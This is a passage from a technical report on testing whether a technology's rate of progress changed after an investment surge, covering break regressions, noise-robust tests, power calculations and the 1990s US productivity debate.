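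The study mostly covers mass production of fixed designs, whereas chips and DNA sequencers improve largely through new designs. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. The cost records stop in 1945, so they can help to estimate how much of the gains during a surge came from production and how much from the passage of time, but they can't show how fast costs fell afterward.

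## Testing for a break in level, in slope or in both

Once a performance series runs a few years past the end of a surge, an analyst can test whether the rate of progress has returned to its old value. The standard tool is a regression that lets the trend line change at certain dates. This requires no comparison technology or model of spending, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst chose those dates and on the kind of noise in the series.

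### The break regressions

For one possible break at date B, the regression is

y(t) = a + b·t + c·J(t) + d·S(t) + u(t)

y is the logarithm of performance and u is the noise. The jump term J(t) is 0 through date B and 1 afterwards. The slope term S(t) is also 0 through B, then counts the years since the break (1, 2, 3 and so on). The trend has slope b before the break and b + d after it, and c is the size of any sudden jump at B.

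Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, considered three cases. If only the level changes, d, the change in slope, is zero and the line jumps but keeps its slope. If only the slope changes, c, the change in level, is zero and the line bends without a jump. If both change, neither term is zero. Perron modeled the crash of 1929 as a change of level and the slower growth of American output after the 1973 oil shock as a change of slope.

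A level shift after an investment surge fits Perron's level case only if the whole gain arrives in one step. A surge that speeds up progress for three years bends the line twice, once where it starts and once where it ends:

y(t) = a + b·t + d₁·S₁(t) + d₂·S₂(t) + u(t)

S₁ counts the years since the start of the surge and S₂ the years since its end. The slope is b before the surge, b + d₁ during it and b + d₁ + d₂ afterwards. If d₁ + d₂ is zero, the slope changes cancel and the surge has left a level shift equal to d₁ times its length. If the sum is positive, some of the increase in slope has lasted. A negative sum means either a pull-forward or a lasting slowdown, and only a third break, where the series rejoins its old line, would tell them apart. Ohanian and Kilian make a related criticism in *Is There a Trend Break in U.S. GNP?* (1998). Standard economic theory implies that wars and depressions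 have large but temporary effects on output, and tests for permanent breaks do not capture these.

Economists often use the same labels to mean something else. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, studied 19 rich countries from 1870 to 2006 and classed any country whose slope changed as a "growth shift". Japan was one of them. It grew about 1.7% a year before the Second World War, 7.64% until the 1973 oil shock and 2.76% afterwards. Sobreira and colleagues classed Japan as a level shift because they compared its last slope with its first. After a surge, the difference that matters is between 1.7% and 2.76%, which the label "growth shift" does not describe.

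### A toy series in doublings

Suppose a technology's performance doubles once a year for five years, twice a year during a three-year surge and once a year for the next three years. It will have doubled 5 times by the end of year 5, 11 times by the end of year 8 and 14 times by the end of year 11.

An analyst who uses data only through year 8 and allows a break in year 5 will estimate slopes of 1 and 2. The rate did double, but S₂ is zero for every year in the data, so the regression cannot estimate d₂.

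By year 11 there are three new points. If measurement noise is independent from year to year, with a constant standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, we can calculate the standard error of the slope of a separate line fitted to years 9, 10 and 11. It is the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the years from their midpoint. Those distances are −1, 0 and 1, so the standard error is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The estimated slope is 1 on average, with a 95% interval of about ±0.7.

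That interval, from 0.3 to 1.7, excludes the surge's rate of 2 but includes 1.5, which would mean that half of the extra speed had lasted. Estimating d₁ + d₂ by comparing the last slope with the slope of the first six points barely widens the interval, because six points fix the early slope fairly well. But if the analyst doesn't know the size of the noise, as the calculation assumes, and has to estimate it from the same twelve points, the interval widens to about ±0.9.

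A regression with too few breaks can give wrong results even without noise. The table shows the best fit to the exact toy series when the computer chooses the break dates.

| Regression on years 0–11 | Best break dates | First slope | Last slope | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One break, lines must meet | Year 4 | 1.02 | 1.52 | Lasting rate change |
| One break, jump allowed | Year 6 | 1.11 | 1.20 | Jump of 1.7 doublings, almost no rate change |
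| Two breaks, lines must meet | Years 5 and 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Level shift of 3 doublings |

A regression that allows one break in slope but no jump in level averages the fast years with the normal ones that followed, so progress seems to have become permanently 50% faster. This error shrinks slowly as data accumulate.

Even the two-break regression is an approximation, because it assumes that progress slows as soon as the surge ends. In the earlier idea-production example, where spending grew at 1.0 a year for three years and then at 0.5, the technology would improve by an average of 0.62 a year over the five years after the surge, compared with 0.50 before it. A precise test over those five years would find a lasting rate change of 24%, although the theory predicts a level shift.

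### Dates chosen after looking

Most analysts choose a break date by looking at a chart. A standard test at the 5% level then gives false positives far more than 5% of the time, because it assumes the date was chosen without looking at the data. Lawrence Christiano measured the size of this problem in *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1988, journal version 1992).

Christiano fitted two models without a break to quarterly US output from 1948 to 1987. One had steady noise, and the other had random-walk noise in which each quarter's growth also depends on the last. He generated 1,000 artificial histories from each model. At 154 possible break dates in every history, he calculated an F statistic, which measures how much adding a jump term and a slope term improves the line's fit, compared with the improvement expected by chance. A statistic above the critical value counts as a significant break.

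| How the analyst sets the 5% critical value | Steady noise | Random-walk noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard statistical table | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Simulation, date fixed in advance in mid-sample | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Simulation, date with the largest F statistic | 10.2 | 12.7 |

None of the histories contained a break, but an analyst who picked the date with the largest F statistic and compared that statistic with the standard table would find a significant break in 98% of the steady-noise histories and nearly all of the random-walk ones.

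In the real data, the largest F statistic was 6.14, for a break in early 1950. According to the standard table, the probability of so large a value by chance is 0.3%. After allowing for the search over break dates, Christiano estimated it at over 40% with steady noise and around 70% with random-walk noise.

Searching a narrower period reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Christiano looked for the largest statistic only in the six years from 1973 to 1978, and used the critical values for a date fixed in advance, he still got false positives in nearly 20% of histories. He added that it is hard to say how narrow a search was, because a researcher may have considered only those six years on the advice of someone who had seen the whole record. *Recursive and sequential tests of the unit root and trend break hypotheses* makes the same point about the oil shock, arguing that a break around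 1973 seems plausible because economists already knew that slower growth had followed.

The most common remedy is to test many possible break dates and raise the critical value to account for the search. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how the largest of many break statistics behaves when there is no break, as recounted in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik, 2022). For a jump in the average of a series without a trend, the 5% critical value is 3.84 if the date is fixed in advance and about 10 if the search covers the middle 90% of a long record. With the search, the jump must therefore be about 3.2 times its standard error to be significant, rather than 1.96 times.

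These tests exclude dates near the ends of the record, where a few points could produce a very large test statistic. They commonly exclude 15% at each end. In a 20-year record, this rules out breaks in the last three years, so the search can't find the end of a surge that ended in that period.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. The analyst first tests for one break against none. If the test detects one, she splits the record there and tests each part the same way, continuing until no part has a significant break. At each stage she also re-estimates all the break dates together. Their theory assumes that the effects of shocks fade and does not cover series with a trend, so it needs changes before it can be applied to technology trends.

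Critical values for a full search guard against false breaks, but Christiano warned that tests using them probably miss many real ones. An analyst who dates the surge from spending data alone, by a rule such as the one described earlier, can use the lower critical value for a date fixed in advance. This holds only if she does not adjust the dates after seeing the performance curve.

Progress may also respond to spending with a delay, so a break date based on spending can be wrong by a year or two. *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks* (Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron, 2007) reviews simulations for a related family of tests, in which a wrong date distorts the false positive rate and makes real effects harder to detect. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with the dates moved by a year or two, and account for all these tests when judging significance.

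### Breaks that random-walk noise imitates

Shocks in a random walk accumulate, so a bent line usually fits the series better than a straight one even when the trend has no break. An ordinary regression treats each year's deviation as separate evidence for the bend, although the deviations may all reflect the same few shocks.

Christiano's simulations combined this problem with the effect of searching. Doornik separated the two by using critical values that allow for the search. He generated 10,000 series of 100 points with no break and applied the Bai–Perron test at the 5% level. Without a correction for persistent noise, the test gave a false positive in 98% to 100% of random walks, depending on the type of break. A common correction, which adjusts the estimated size of the noise for correlation between neighbouring years, still left false positives in 43% to 55% of them.

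If the analyst knows that the noise is a random walk, she can put yearly changes into the regression instead of levels:

Δy(t) = b + d₁·J₁(t) + d₂·J₂(t) + n(t)

J₁ is 1 after the surge starts and J₂ is 1 after it ends, so each change in slope becomes a jump in the average yearly change. Aizcorbe and colleagues tested chip prices in this form. In the toy series with random-walk shocks of 0.5 a year, the average of the last three changes is 1, give or take 0.6.

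When the noise around a trend is stationary, yearly changes are a poor basis for estimating the slope. The average change over a period depends only on its first and last points, so the regression ignores the points in between, which would help to estimate the slope of a trend line.

Testing for the kind of noise first is difficult because the result depends on whether the trend has a break. Perron showed that standard tests mistake a series with steady noise around a bent trend for a random walk. A popular response is to search for the break date that gives the strongest evidence against a random walk, but this method allows for a break only if the noise is steady. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2014) show in *On infimum Dickey–Fuller unit root tests* that when a random walk has a slope break in the first two-thirds of a long record, this method is practically certain to conclude, wrongly,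 that the noise is steady.

### Tests that work with either kind of noise

Econometricians have developed several tests that do not require the analyst to know the kind of noise. Timothy Vogelsang published the first in 2001. The method of Perron and Yabu (2005), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, works as follows:

1. For one candidate date, fit the regression with its break terms and keep the deviations from the line.
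2. Estimate how much of each year's deviation carries over to the next. This share, α, is 0 for independent noise and 1 for a random walk. Estimates tend to be too low, so add a correction.
3. If α is close enough to 1, set it to exactly 1. According to Doornik, Perron and Yabu's rule for 100 observations is to do this when the corrected estimate is above 0.9.
4. From every term in the regression, subtract α times its value in the previous year, and fit the regression again. If α is 0, this leaves the levels unchanged. If α is 1, it turns them into yearly changes.
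5. Test the break terms in this new regression, repeat for every candidate date, and combine the results into one statistic that gives most weight to the strongest dates.

Setting α to exactly 1 matters because a small error in α near 1 would otherwise have a large effect on the test. The critical values are then nearly the same for both kinds of noise, and an analyst can use the larger of the two. Kejriwal and Perron extended the method to several breaks in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*. When the test excludes 15% of the record at each end, their 5% critical value for a second slope break is 2.19 with steady noise and 2.22 with a random walk. If the break date is fixed in advance, Perron and Yabu's test uses ordinary chi-square critical values, so taking the date from spending records makes the test simpler as well as more sensitive.

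Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2006), in *Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, calculate two statistics to test for a slope change. One uses the levels and suits steady noise, and the other uses the yearly changes and suits a random walk. Their test is a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on a separate check of how steady the series looks. Doornik proposes calculating a similar pair and using the larger one.

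### False positives and missed breaks in short records

Doornik compared these tests on simulated series of 100 points with no break. The table shows how often each test wrongly found a change in slope at the 5% level.

| Noise in the simulated series | Uncorrected test | Perron–Yabu | Harvey–Leybourne–Taylor | Doornik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| 90% of each deviation carries over | 91.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
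| Random walk | 97.7% | 8.6% | 17.5% | 11.4% |
| Random walk, neighbouring changes correlated at 0.5 | not reported | 12.3% | 23.9% | 10.5% |

The newer tests are far better than the uncorrected one, but none of them keeps its false positive rate at 5% in every case. The last row is probably the closest to technology data, since the forecast errors for Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies implied a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring yearly changes. With such noise, the Harvey–Leybourne–Taylor test run at the 5% level has a false positive rate of almost one in four.

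The tests also miss real breaks, especially when a series has more than one. Doornik tested for a second slope break in simulated series that had either one or two. Each series had 60 points, about the length of a long annual record, and each break changed the slope by half the size of a typical yearly shock. For a technology whose noise is typical for its rate of improvement in Farmer and Lafond's data, this is a speed-up of about 40%.

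| Test for a second break | Independent noise: only one exists | Independent noise: two exist | Random walk: only one exists | Random walk: two exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perron–Yabu, extended by Kejriwal and Perron | 10% | 97% | 15% | 16% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Taylor, extended by Sobreira and Nunes | 0% | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Doornik | 6% | 98% | 11% | 11% |

With random-walk noise, the tests reported a second break about equally often whether or not there was one, so the result was almost uninformative. For a surge, the second break matters most because it marks the return to the old rate. A surge that doubled the rate of progress would produce larger breaks than these and be easier to detect, but few technologies have 60 years of data.

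Kejriwal and Perron report that their procedure works well in simulations, but Doornik notes that those simulations used 120 to 360 observations. In his own comparison, the test he designed performs slightly better than the extended Perron–Yabu test when only the slope changes, and the difference is larger when a jump can accompany each slope change. In 60-point random walks with a single break, the extended Perron–Yabu test falsely detected a second break 34% of the time, compared with 14% for Doornik's test.

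During a surge the slope rises and then falls, and a test that allows only one break may detect neither change because the two partly cancel. In Kejriwal and Lopez's data, tests for a single break found no break in France or Switzerland, while the test for two breaks against one gave strong evidence of change in both countries. They therefore ran the two-break test on every country, regardless of the single-break result.

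They also allowed at most two breaks in 137 years of data. More breaks would have left too few observations in each segment. A regression with enough breaks can also fit any random walk, because a random walk is in effect a series with a small break every year. By the same standard, a 20-year technology record is too short to search for two breaks at unknown dates.

### Whether the two lines must meet

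The analyst must also decide whether to allow a jump at each break. In the two-break regression above, the lines meet at the break dates. This constraint suits a surge that gradually speeds up progress, and it gives more precise estimates because points before a break help determine the line after it. In the toy series, the interval for the last slope is ±0.4 if the lines must meet and ±0.7 if they need not.

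The extra precision is misleading if the series jumps. Suppose the testers of the toy technology switch to an easier test in year 9, which raises all later scores by one doubling. A regression whose lines must meet turns part of this jump into slope and estimates the last slope at 1.33 instead of 1. The analyst would report that a third of the surge's extra speed had lasted, when none of it had.

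If the break date is uncertain, the data usually can't show whether the break is in level, in slope or in both. A jump of half a doubling at the start of the toy surge gives almost the same line as a surge that began half a year earlier. With random-walk noise, a jump also looks exactly like one large yearly shock. Kejriwal and Lopez therefore do not report sizes for the jumps that accompany their slope breaks.

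The best reason to include a jump term is outside evidence, such as a new version of a test or a new production method. In the DNA sequencing record, the January 2008 change of method would justify one. Without such evidence, the analyst should fit the model with and without the jump term and report both results.

Software can determine this choice without the analyst noticing. Doornik shows that the standard program for finding several breaks, written by Bai and Perron, does not work when only the slope may change. In a six-year series with a break after year 3, the slope term should be 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The program instead gives the last three years a separate trend of 4, 5, 6, which lets the line jump. Christiano's regression has a similar problem because it multiplies the calendar date by a term that switches on at the break. The lines before and after the break then meet only if the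 jump coefficient exactly offsets the slope change multiplied by the date of the break, so setting that coefficient to zero would force a jump.

### Formal tests, BIC and forecast errors

Instead of testing a break term, an analyst can compare whole models. Many use the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of observations, RSS the sum of squared deviations from the fitted line, and k the number of estimated coefficients. The model with the lowest value is preferred, so an extra coefficient has to improve the fit by enough to offset the penalty for adding it.

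When the record is short, BIC favors a slope change on much weaker evidence than a formal test requires. Suppose an analyst fits two models to the toy series, both with the two break dates known and lines that meet. One model forces the last slope to equal the first, which is a level shift, and the other leaves the last slope free. With 12 observations, BIC favors the free slope whenever it differs from the first slope by more than 1.36 standard errors. If the truth is a level shift with steady noise, BIC would by chance mistake it for a rate change or a slowdown about 21% of the time with 12 observations and about 4% of the time with 100.

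These rates apply when the break dates are known. If the analyst searches for the dates, each date should count as an extra coefficient, though this only roughly corrects for the search. BIC in this form also assumes independent noise, so if the noise is a random walk, it tends to select too many breaks for the same reason as an uncorrected test.

A formal test controls false positives better than BIC does, but its default assumption is no change in slope. In a short record it will often miss a real, lasting change, which biases the result toward a level shift. BIC treats the two models more evenly. Doornik sees testing as complementary to a third approach, in which the analyst adds breaks and other terms to a model until the residuals look like normally distributed noise.

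Analysts can also fit each model to the early part of the record and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Suppose an analyst in year 8 of the toy series fits a model with a break in year 5 and a straight line through all the data so far. The break model forecasts 13, 15 and 17 doublings for the next three years, and the straight line forecasts 11.3, 12.7 and 14.0. The actual values are 12, 13 and 14, so the straight line is much more accurate.

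The straight line wins by luck, however. Its slope of 1.33 is wrong for every period, it passes one doubling below the actual value in year 8, and it would overshoot from year 11 onwards. If the surge's rate had lasted, the break model would have been exactly right and the straight line would have missed by up to three doublings. One surge gives only one comparison, and the result mostly reflects what happened after the surge. Forecast errors become informative when the analyst can average them over many technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did to choose between kinds of noise.

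### Order of tests and what to report

Kejriwal and Lopez show why the order of tests matters. They simulated series that had one large jump and no change of slope. A joint test for either kind of change rejected stability in a substantial share of the random walks, and many researchers would read this as evidence of a new growth rate. A test of the slope that allows for a jump makes this mistake less often. For a surge, a sensible order is:

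1. Set the start and end dates from spending, and list any change of test, index or production method that justifies a jump term.
2. Fit the two-break regression to the levels and to the yearly changes, and calculate d₁ + d₂ with its interval in both.
3. Test for slope changes with a method that works for either kind of noise, allowing for jumps. Include the two-break test even if the single-break test finds nothing.
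4. Test for jumps only if the slope appears stable.
5. If the record is long enough, search for break dates without using the spending data, and apply the larger critical values. If the best dates are far from the surge, look for another cause.
6. Repeat the regression with lines that meet and lines that need not, and with the dates moved by a year.

The report should give the rule for choosing the dates, the number of versions tried, and the slope before, during and after the surge. The most important figure is d₁ + d₂, with its interval under both kinds of noise. An interval that includes zero does not establish a level shift, since it may also include large rate changes. For the toy series with steady noise, the analyst would write that the technology now improves by 1.0 doublings a year, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.7. She could rule out that all the extra speed lasted, but not that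 half of it did, and she would need more years of data to narrow the interval.

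## How many years after a surge the test needs

An analyst can calculate in advance how many years of data she will need after a surge. The number depends on the length of the record before the surge, the size and type of the noise, and the size of the change she wants to detect. With random-walk noise, she often needs more than ten years, and some large changes stay hard to detect however long she waits.

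### The smallest detectable change

Suppose a technology has 15 years of data before its surge and noise with a standard deviation of 0.30 a year in natural logs. After the surge, the analyst compares the new rate of progress with the old one and tests the difference at the 5% level. To be significant, the estimated difference must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. If the true difference is exactly that large, half of all estimates will fall short by chance and the test will miss the change half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the usual standard for power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

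smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

With steady noise, the analyst fits one trend line before the surge and one after it. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, the variance of a slope fitted to n yearly points is

12 · s² / (n · (n² − 1))

The variance of the estimated slope is 0.0003 for the 15 earlier points and 0.0090 for five later ones. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is the square root of the summed variances, about 0.097. The smallest detectable change in slope after five years is about 2.8 times that, or 0.27.

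With random-walk noise, each rate is an average of n yearly changes, so its variance is s²/n. This variance is 0.0060 for the 15 earlier changes and 0.0180 for five later ones. The difference between the two rates therefore has a standard error of 0.155, and the smallest detectable change in the rate is 0.43.

| Years of data after the surge | Steady noise | Random walk, independent shocks | Random walk, correlated shocks |
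|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.45 between consecutive yearly changes, the value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors. The bottom row is above zero because later data cannot improve the estimate of the old rate, which is based on 15 years of noisy data.

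Suppose a technology improved at 0.40 a year before the surge, doubling every 21 months, and settles at 0.20 afterward, doubling every 42 months. With independent random-walk shocks, this change of 0.20 is smaller than every figure in the third column. The test has a 25% chance of detecting it after five years, 37% after ten and 50% after twenty, and the chance never rises above 73%. After ten years at the lower rate, the technology has improved 7.4 times less than it would have at the old rate, yet the test will probably not detect a significant change. With correlated shocks, the test would miss even a complete halt in progress about a third of the time after ten years.

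Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. After five years with independent random-walk shocks, an estimated change must exceed 0.30 to be significant. If the true change is 0.20, every significant estimate is at least 50% too large.

These figures apply if the analyst knows the size of the noise and takes the surge dates from spending records. If she has to estimate the noise from the same twenty yearly changes, the 0.43 in the table rises to about 0.46. If she searches the performance data for the break date instead of using spending records, the higher critical value raises the smallest detectable change by over 40%.

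Measuring more often does not help when the noise is a random walk, because the average change still depends only on the first and last values. It does help with steady noise, provided the errors in neighbouring measurements are independent. A longer record before the surge helps in both cases, but slowly. With 30 years of data instead of 15, the analyst could detect the halved rate with 80% power after 43 years.

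Reducing the noise helps far more. If she could halve it to 0.15, she would need only seven years of data to detect the same change. Economists judging American productivity as the figures came in and climate scientists looking for faster warming both tried to reduce the noise in their data.

### American productivity in the 1990s

US labour productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, grew by almost 3% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth then returned to about 3%, following a surge in spending on computers. *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?* (Filardo, 1995) reports that inflation-adjusted investment in computers and related equipment grew by 20% a year before 1991 and 32% a year afterwards.

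This is probably the best-documented attempt to judge a change of rate while it was happening. Government agencies published trend estimates every year, and researchers have kept the figures that were available at each date, so they can compare estimates based only on those figures with estimates made in hindsight.

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, note that the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth is about as large as the trend shifts of the 1970s and 1990s. If the change equals one standard deviation of the yearly noise and the slow period provides 22 earlier years of data, the power formula gives about 12 later years for a test to reach 80% power. Someone who relied on yearly productivity figures would have had to wait until about the end of 2007.

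In 1995 Filardo, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, tested whether trend productivity growth had sped up. In the conventional data, a standard search found a break at the end of 1990, with trend growth of 1.0% a year before it and 1.7% after. The result appeared to have only a 0.2% probability of arising by chance. But productivity normally rebounds after a recession, and there had been one in 1990–91. When Filardo simulated data with that rebound and allowed for the search over dates, the probability rose to 1.2%. The test had first reached the 5% significance level with data for the last quarter of 1994, so the evidence depended on three recent quarters.

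The measurement method also distorted those quarters the most. The conventional data valued all output at 1987 prices. Computer prices were falling by about 14% a year, so by 1995 each new computer counted for much more than buyers were paying for it, which inflated growth. The government was about to switch to a chain-weighted measure, which updates the prices every year. In the chain-weighted data the break disappeared, with probabilities of 98% in the standard test and 79% in the adjusted one, and productivity had followed a steady trend of 1.1% a year since the early 1970s. Filardo therefore concluded that the trend had not steepened and that the 1990 break, for which the study is sometimes remembered, was an artefact.

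Filardo's argument from the data was sound, but he also argued, wrongly, that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter. He multiplied their share of the capital stock, about 2%, by the 12-point rise in investment growth and put their contribution at 0.002%. The product is actually 0.24 percentage points, a third of the apparent speed-up. This is an upper limit, since many of the purchases only replaced old machines, but it is too large to dismiss.

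### How the published figures changed

Filardo's data stopped in mid-1995, just before the speed-up that economists now recognise. The speed-up was hard to see for several years afterwards, partly because the first published figures were too low. Edge and colleagues collected the figures as they stood each January. The table shows some of them, with the average long-run forecast from a regular survey of professional forecasters.

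| Growth of productivity, % | As published in 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1995 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| In 1996 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| In 1997 | – | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| In 1998 | – | – | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Long-run forecast | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The first estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was 0.7%, which was revised to 2.5% two years later. Even with perfect statistical methods, an economist in early 1997 would have concluded that productivity growth was slowing. Forecasters barely changed their estimates of the trend until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. Part of that increase came from a new way of calculating national output, which also raised measured growth for the years before 1995.

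Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces the forecasters' behaviour. Each year, the old estimate of the trend moves a fixed share of the way towards the latest growth figure:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

The small share limits the effect of noise on the estimate but makes it slow to adjust. If the true trend jumps and growth then stays exactly at the new rate, this rule closes 46% of the gap after five years and 70% after ten. Doubling the share would speed up the adjustment, but in the 1990s it made the estimates swing much more than the forecasters' own. The rule followed the forecasts closely only when Edge and colleagues applied it to the figures published at the time. With revised data, it showed a steady rise through the late 1990s that nobody could have seen then.

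The slowdown of the 1970s took even longer to recognise. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put the trend at 2.8% a year in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Its estimate reached the new rate about six years after the date economists now give for the break.

Robert Gordon, an economist of long-run growth, was the best-known sceptic of the 1990s speed-up. In 2000 he attributed about half of it to the business cycle, since firms use their workers more intensively in a boom, and much of the rest to the computer industry alone. Ray Fair also objected that late 1995 was a low point in the cycle, so growth measured from then looks too fast. In *Testing for a New Economy in the 1990s*, he found only a modest rise in long-run productivity growth.

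Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, object that Gordon had to assume a trend for output before he could measure how far the economy was running above its normal capacity. If he had assumed that this trend had sped up, the economy would have seemed less overheated, and he would have attributed less of the productivity gain to the business cycle. Productivity figures alone could not show which assumption was right.

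Gordon raised his estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. By then productivity had kept growing fast through the 2001 recession, and he wrote that the new results refuted his earlier position.

### A model with two growth rates

James Kahn and Robert Rich, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to shorten the wait by adding other data. In standard growth theory, hourly pay and consumption per hour worked follow the same long-run trend as productivity. A temporary change in one series need not appear in the others, but a change in the common trend should eventually appear in all three. Kahn and Rich also included hours worked, which helps separate the business cycle from the trend.

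Their model assumes that the trend occasionally switches between two growth rates. It estimates both rates from the data, along with the probability that the economy is in the faster one at each date. The estimates were 2.9% and 1.3% a year. The switch to fast growth was dated to around 1997, a year or so later than most dates based on productivity alone.

Using data through the end of 1998, the 2003 version gave a 69% probability that the economy was in the fast regime. That probability passed 90% in the first quarter of 1999 and 95% with data through the end of that year. Without the additional series, using only productivity and hours, the model still gave a probability of about 50% in 2002.

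The 2003 test was not fully real-time, because it used revised data and a model fitted to the whole record. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) addressed the first problem by running the model on the data as published each August. The probability of fast growth rose clearly in 1998 and was close to the value estimated in hindsight by 1999. According to the paper, the model would have given a first sign within a year and a conclusive one within two.

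That is an impressive result, but part of the speed comes from the model's assumptions. A test that is given the two possible growth rates only has to choose between them, which would cut the wait for 80% power on yearly productivity data alone from about 12 years to eight. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, objects that the model treats any speed-up after the 1980s as a return to the growth of the 1960s. He adds that its probabilities leave out the uncertainty in its estimated parameters. An analyst in 1997 also had no reason to prefer this model to others, since Kahn and Rich designed it after the speed-up had become apparent.

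The faster response also brought more false alarms. The probability of a return to fast growth reached 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992. In hindsight, the same model's probabilities for those years were 10%, 8% and 5%.

### The verdict of November 2006 and what followed

In mid-2005 the model began to signal that growth was slowing again, because hourly pay was rising unusually slowly. The signal lasted about a year, until the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its pay figures upwards. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich put the probability that the economy was in the slow regime below 5%. They described the signal as a brief "false alarm" and expected a trend of nearly 3% to continue.

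Later research places the end of the fast growth at or before that date. Equitable Growth's *Must-read* quotes a study by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, who date the slowdown to 2004. Productivity grew about as slowly after 2004 as it had in the 1970s and 1980s, so they call the years from 1995 to 2004 a one-time upward shift in the level of productivity. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites updates of the Kahn–Rich model that show a return to slow growth in 2005, and 2014 statistical tests by Fernald and by Luo and Startz that date the slowdown to around 2006. The date is therefore uncertain by about two years, even with a decade of hindsight, though some of the disagreement comes from the studies' different measures of productivity.

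The model's own estimate for early 2006 was even less stable. In September 2006, the estimated probability that the economy had been in the slow regime in the first quarter of that year was well under 10%. By December 2008 it was well over 95%, and 15 months later it was under 60%. Van Norden reports these figures from the New York Fed's published updates.

The Australian paper disputes that the long-run rate rose at all in the 1990s. It fits a model of the whole economy to seven quarterly series from 1964 to 2014, including consumption, investment, wages and interest rates. The estimates show a single break, probably in the early 1970s, when long-run growth of total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) halved from 0.6% to 0.3% a quarter. The model treats the 1990s as a temporary transition to a higher level of productivity. This conclusion depends partly on the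 assumption that random shocks can keep productivity growth high for several years without changing its long-run rate, but it held when the model allowed several breaks.

By the definitions used here, the 1990s speed-up was most likely a level shift. Productivity grew 1.5 points faster for nine years, which raised it by about 14%, and growth then returned to roughly its old rate. Kahn and Rich were right that growth had sped up and that the boom was not the only cause, because the faster rate outlasted the 2001 recession, but they were wrong to expect it to continue. *Do We Have a "New" Macroeconomy?*, from the same period, also forecast that the faster growth would last at least a decade. A test that detects a new rate measures how fast progress has been since the break, which is weak evidence about how long that rate will continue.

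Some researchers doubt that the evidence supports any break in the 1990s. Van Norden reviews tests of productivity data that ended between 2001 and 2003. Most of the tests found a break, but at various dates between 1994 and 1998, and one found it in output per hour but not in output per person. Benati's study let the trend change gradually instead of in jumps. Its 90% range for the current trend was 1.6 percentage points wide, as large as the gap between Kahn and Rich's two regimes.

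### Tests for the last few years of a record

Standard searches for a break skip the last 15% of a record, so they cannot detect a change in the period that usually matters most. The older Chow test can compare a few recent observations with all the earlier ones, but with so few it assumes independent, normally distributed noise, which technology data rarely have. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews 2003) presents a method that avoids those assumptions and works even with a single observation after the change.

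*Tests for an end-of-sample bubble in financial time series* (Astill, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) summarises a method for testing the last few observations in a record. The analyst calculates a test statistic from those observations, then calculates the same statistic for earlier stretches of equal length. The earlier values show how large the statistic gets by chance, so she can take the critical value from the technology's own history.

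A simplified version shows how this works for a technology with 15 yearly changes before a break and three after it:

1. Average the last three changes and measure how far this average is from the old rate.
2. Do the same for every run of three consecutive years in the earlier record. There are 13 such runs.
3. Count how many of the 13 are at least as far from the old rate as the latest one.

If no earlier run is as extreme as the latest, the latest is the most extreme of 14. This would happen at least one time in 14, or 7%, even if there were no break, so the analyst cannot get below the 5% level however large the change. She would need at least 20 earlier runs, which take 22 years of earlier data.

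This method controls false positives, but it adds no information to the last three years of data. In the worked example with independent random-walk shocks, the smallest change an ordinary test could detect after three years is 0.53, and letting the earlier record set the critical value does not lower it. The method also detects any kind of instability, so one exceptional year can produce the same result as a new rate. It requires the noise to be about as large as before, but a technology may become more erratic during a surge, as new firms and untested methods appear.

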